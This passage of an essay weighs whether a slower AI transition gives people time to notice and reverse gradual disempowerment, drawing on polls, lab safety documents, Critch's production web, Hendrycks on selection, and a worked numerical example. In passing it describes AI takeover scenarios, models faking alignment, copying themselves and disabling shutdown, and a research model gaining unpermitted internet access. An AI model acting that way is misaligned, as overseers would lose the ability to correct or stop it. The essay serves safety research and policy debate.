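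The history of kings is similarly mixed. The commenter who disputed Kulveit's comparison with the British monarchy pointed to the American Revolution and the execution of Louis XVI as well as the earlier English revolts. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully, but they had seen what happened to kings who resisted. But the same commenter also attributed the loss of royal power to persuasion. Kings and aristocrats read Voltaire and other witty commoners, and some sincerely came to believe that they should have less power.

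Polls suggest that people are already uneasy about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll cited by Our World in Data, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This makes it hard to believe that the public would fail to notice the whole transition. However, someone can fear extinction, or want AI to slow down, without noticing that elections or strikes achieve less than they used to. Gradual disempowerment was still unfamiliar enough around the same time that CBS News titled a report on it *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

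### Would honest AI advisers warn people?

People might not need to notice the loss themselves. If AI systems do what their users want, a minister or company director could ask one whether a planned reorganisation would leave any human in control. One critic of the gradual disempowerment paper found it hard to believe that very powerful people would never ask for such advice before their own organisations managed to deceive them. On this view, shareholders and board members would ask because they want to keep their power, and they wouldn't need to coordinate with anyone. Another commenter noted that if only 1% of people listened to such advice, that 1% could still keep its share of influence over the future, so humanity as a whole would lose a great deal but not everything.

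One reply was that organisations may not have time to ask. If AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, a company that waits days for its managers to think could lose to one that doesn't wait. The critic answered that people could let AI make the decisions, as long as it reported honestly to them and they still decided what to do with the profits.

People may also prefer not to hear the answer. Political leaders regularly choose bad advisers when better ones are available. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that an AI that follows the preferences of unwise people won't supply the wisdom they lack, a problem he calls "conservation of wisdom". If someone would rather not question a cherished belief, an obedient AI may not challenge it. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues collected give this objection some support, since users liked conversations that could mislead them. But a shareholder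 with a fortune at stake has more reason to want the truth than someone looking for comfort after a break-up. The argument that honest advisers would warn people is therefore more convincing when applied to the powerful than to everyone else, and warnings that only the powerful heeded would do little to prevent power concentration.

### Warning shots and slow drift

An accident is easier to notice than drift because it happens at a particular time. From September 20 to October 1, 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. So a sudden incident can make a leading developer pause this work, at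 least briefly. It helped that one company controlled the models and that cutting the connection was an obvious fix.

Drift rarely produces anything comparable. The fall in employee compensation below half of national income comes fairly close, because it gave journalists a date and a number to report. But nobody's working life changes when the figure goes from 50.1% to 49.6%, and no one can order the decline to stop. Mass layoffs would attract far more attention. Jedlička observes that their political effect depends on whether the public blames AI for them, even if something else caused them. Many other changes would never look like events, such as a minister starting to read an AI summary instead of the full report, or a police force replacing its officers with machines as they retire.

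The speed of a change affects whether people notice it. If a bank cuts half its staff over twenty years by not replacing people who leave, few outsiders will notice, but the same cuts in a month would be national news. In a fast transition, more of the loss would come in shocks like this. A slow one would leave more time for accidents that could alert people, although they may learn nothing from a laboratory accident about their shrinking influence over a ministry.

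Christiano worries that catching small failures may remove the medium-sized warnings. OpenAI's new controls are sensible, and if they work, fewer models will reach the internet without permission. The public may then take the lack of incidents as proof of safety, even though the remaining failures could be harder to detect. Developers can reduce this problem by publishing their near misses, so that people learn of the danger without suffering the damage. A gradual loss of power may produce no near misses, so someone would have to decide in advance what change in an indicator, such as labour's share of income, should count as an alarm.

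## Does more time make correction easier?

A warning is useful only if people can still act on it, and the main argument for a slow transition is that it gives them time to do so. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued that a gradual transition would let people experience each system's benefits and faults for themselves, and give governments time to write rules and the economy time to adjust, while mistakes still did fairly little harm. OpenAI favoured iterative deployment because it wanted to avoid situations in which humanity has only one chance to get something right. But it expected even a transition that began slowly to speed up near the end, when developers might have to coordinate on slowing down.

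OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explained that this argument depends on progress being fairly smooth. If AGI arrived in one jump, developers could only practise for it by treating today's systems as more dangerous than they seemed, as OpenAI said it did when it held back GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. If progress is continuous, the current system is the best guide to the next. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed this account of GPT-2, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. He argued that OpenAI had released the model in stages, so it was already deploying iteratively, and that caution was part of this method from the start.

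In July 2026 OpenAI reported that limited use inside the company had revealed failures its tests had missed, and took this as further support for iterative deployment. But it has also begun to ask for more evidence before anyone uses a model. Its September paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, proposed that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

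OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, keeps development in small steps and adds checks between them. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, describes three stages: research, staff use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

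All this works best for faults that show up quickly and engineers can trace to a particular model. Withdrawing a faulty model doesn't bring back the staff that customers dismissed when they reorganised around it. Each release also encourages more businesses to hand work to AI, so releases increase people's dependence on AI even as they teach people about it. Testing a model on OpenAI's own staff first may make it safer without giving courts or schools more time to adapt.

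### Institutions that can't keep up

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, imagined the scientific and political changes of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. Scientists would test the first atomic bomb about 200 days after discovering nuclear fission. The Second World War would last about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led them to choose a much riskier course.

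MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to roughly double every year. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold each year once it matches the human total. Slow experiments, such as drug trials, would still delay some fields, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century's progress in ten years is more likely than not once AI reaches that point.

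Rapid progress is dangerous because some things don't speed up with it. If everything sped up equally, people would live through the same history faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare rapid progress to living through the last century's technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI could help a government draft a law in an afternoon, but legislators would still need to understand it, and voters might still wait years for the next election. This argument counts against claim B (that a slow transition is more dangerous than a fast one) because it gives a specific reason why speed makes correction harder. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that rapid progress would be worse overall than progress at the usual rate.

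They want to slow the intelligence explosion, for example through compulsory safety tests before release, though they think such rules would probably need international agreement. A leading country could also build a large enough lead to slow down without being overtaken. They also suggest starting the explosion earlier. Improving AI software faster now would leave fewer improvements for later, when AI could make them all very quickly. The danger would come sooner, but the peak pace of progress would be less extreme, and people would have longer to use good AI advice before it. Finally, they propose agreeing in advance on a trigger that marks the start of the explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers.

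Tom Davidson, who also works at Forethought, is less worried about gradual disempowerment. He thinks people can deal with many gradual problems as they emerge, with help from much better AI than today's, whereas a coup or an AI takeover has to be prevented. On this view, researchers with limited time should work on sudden dangers first and leave much of the work on gradual disempowerment to later researchers, who will have better tools.

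MacAskill and Moorhouse also think it makes sense to leave some problems to later AI. But they warn against waiting when the problem will arrive before the help does, or when the chance to solve it will pass first. They put competitive pressures in the second group, and their discussion of them includes the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Waiting for better AI improves the available advice, but people may lose the power to follow it. For example, an agreement to share power is easiest before anyone knows who will have it. Today the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of having them all. Once one of them had won, it would have little reason to share. Davidson's own proposal to give everyone capital could face the same difficulty if a few owners had already become rich enough to block it.

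### Competition that no company can stop

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch described how people could fail to correct a problem even with plenty of time. His post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* is about processes that are "agent-agnostic", meaning that the people, companies or machines taking part can be replaced, and "robust", meaning that the process continues even when some of them leave or try to change it.

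His main example is the "production web". Software companies sell an AI assistant that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can run their staff directly, and companies gradually use it to replace everyone up to the chief executive. Companies that automate less fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, leaving human-run businesses a shrinking part of the market. At first people enjoy plentiful, cheap goods. But board members are overwhelmed and can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies keep using up resources that people need and machines don't, including land, water and eventually oxygen.

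If the owner of an automated steelworks withdrew from the web of automated companies, its customers would buy steel elsewhere, its suppliers would find other buyers, and the web would continue with one fewer human in charge. A law that applied to every steelworks could work even though one owner's restraint would not, so extra time helps if governments use it to pass such a law. If companies use the time to automate further, the law becomes harder to enforce. Critch also described fast versions of this scenario, so he didn't think the process had to be slow to be dangerous.

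Christiano replied that this was largely a failure to align the companies' AI. He argued that if each system did what the shareholders wanted, it wouldn't destroy the things they needed to live. His reply raises again the disputed question of whether owning capital would keep people in control. Critch's point about competition still applies to everyone who isn't a shareholder, and to shareholders who would accept a safety rule only if their rivals had to follow it.

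Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a more general version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection can occur outside biology, wherever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems seem to meet all three conditions. Developers build different models, base new ones on the designs and data of the old, and copy whatever sells. Hendrycks argued that competition would favour systems that gain influence and protect themselves, even if nobody intended to build such systems. If deceiving a customer or breaking a rule brings in business, systems that do it will tend to spread.

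A longer transition could do harm by allowing more rounds of selection, which acts over generations of AI systems. With a new generation every six months, a two-year transition would include four rounds of selection, and a twenty-year transition would include forty. But the longer transition would also give regulators forty opportunities to change which systems succeed.

Hendrycks's three conditions show that selection will happen, but not which traits it will favour. That depends on what buyers can check and what the law punishes. Farmers bred wolves' descendants to be tame, and AI customers can likewise choose systems that behave well. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that people will prefer honest and reliable models, in which case competition would favour honesty. But customers can select only for what they notice and care about, and Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations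 that risked misleading them.

### Lessons that may not carry over

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives another reason to doubt that time is enough, which applies even without competition and even if people notice they are losing power. He argues that at some point an AI system will be able to defeat humanity if it tries, and that everything researchers know about controlling such a system will come from systems that couldn't. If their methods fail on the first system that can, nobody will be left in a position to improve them.

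Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, developed this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare building a powerful AI to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe for years on the ground, but conditions in space may differ from their tests in ways they didn't foresee, and after launch they often can't reach the probe to repair it. Likewise, a weak AI may behave well because it can't get away with misbehaving. An AI strong enough to overpower humans would be in a new situation, however slowly developers had built up to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a related difficulty. A carmaker can recall a faulty model, but a misaligned AI might pretend to be aligned until it had copied itself and disabled any way to shut it down.

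Christiano has long expected people to learn from smaller failures. In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky on takeoff speeds, he expected weaker AI systems to do whatever stronger ones would later do, only somewhat less well, and to transform the economy before the stronger ones arrived. Yudkowsky thought regulation and slow adoption might prevent much of that economic change before AI became dangerous, so the world would get less practice than Christiano hoped. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, a safety method has to handle only a small increase in capability each time. But small steps don't help if a system's behaviour depends on whether it could win a conflict with people, because that can change from one model to the next.

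OpenAI partly concedes the point in its 2025 document, which calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The disagreement is over how much of what people learn from one system applies to the next. Yudkowsky's argument weakens claim C (that slowness gives people enough time to notice and correct what goes wrong) because people may learn the wrong lessons from extra years of experiments. It doesn't support claim B, because a fast takeoff would have the same untested final step with less preparation. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban the development of such systems internationally, which would itself give people more time.

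### A worked example

Whether a slower transition makes correction easier depends on what makes people react. Suppose, for illustration, that human influence starts at 100 and falls by the same amount every year. If it falls below 40, people can no longer recover it. A response takes five years to work, and influence keeps falling until then.

People might react once their influence has fallen by a total of 20 points. Or they might react only when it falls by more than 5 points in a single year, which they would discover at the end of the first year.

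| Fall per year | Influence reaches 40 after | People react once 20 points are lost | People react only to a yearly fall above 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 20 years | About 8 years to spare | They never respond |
| 6 points | 10 years | Nearly 2 years to spare | 4 years to spare |
| 20 points | 3 years | 3 years too late | 3 years too late |

For people who watch the total, a slower fall is always better. If influence falls 3 points a year, they have lost 20 points after six years and eight months. Their response takes effect five years later, when influence is still at 65. They can cope with any fall slower than 8 points a year.

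If people watch only the yearly change, a slower fall can be more dangerous than a faster one. They can stop a fall of 6 points a year, but a fall of 3 points a year never alarms them, and after 20 years they have lost the ability to recover. A fall of 20 points a year alarms them immediately but leaves too little time to respond. Only falls of between 5 and 10 points a year are both fast enough to notice and slow enough to stop. Claim B therefore requires people to judge their position mainly by recent change, much as Twitter users did with the weather.

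The example is too optimistic in assuming that people can respond just as well after losing influence, because strikes, votes and court cases may all be weaker by then. Suppose instead that people with half their original influence get half as much done each year. If influence falls by 3 points a year and people react after losing 20 points, their response now takes about seven years, and they still finish with six years to spare. If they wait until they have lost 40 points, they fail, whereas at full strength they would have finished with more than a year and a half to spare.

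A slower fall is still safer for people who watch the total, but they now need an earlier alarm. The fastest fall they can survive is now just under 5 points a year, down from 8. Yudkowsky's objection is harder to put into the table because it is about whether the response works at all.

### Attempts to set the pace in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development. According to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with his staff by September. He wanted rival laboratories to join, though agreement looked difficult. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called for a slowdown in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*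 (November 2026), he opposed a general pause but proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor.

On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

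The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. These omissions matter because whoever holds back first is at a disadvantage. Constantin notes that OpenAI said its September pause came at "a real competitive cost", which is the pressure Critch described. OpenAI has also promised to advocate international standards on when development should slow or stop.

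A limit of this kind would give people a fixed threshold to watch, as in the worked example, but it would measure the ability of models rather than the influence of people. A government could hand over most of its decisions to models that were well below the limit. Slower progress would give people longer to notice and reverse this, but they would need a separate measure of human influence to detect it.

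Legislators could require restraint but have not yet done so. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI by December 4, and none had become law. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If that delay applied to the limits, they would begin in mid-2028 even if Congress passed the bill immediately. According to forecasts by Lifland and colleagues, AI might already have surpassed top experts by then.
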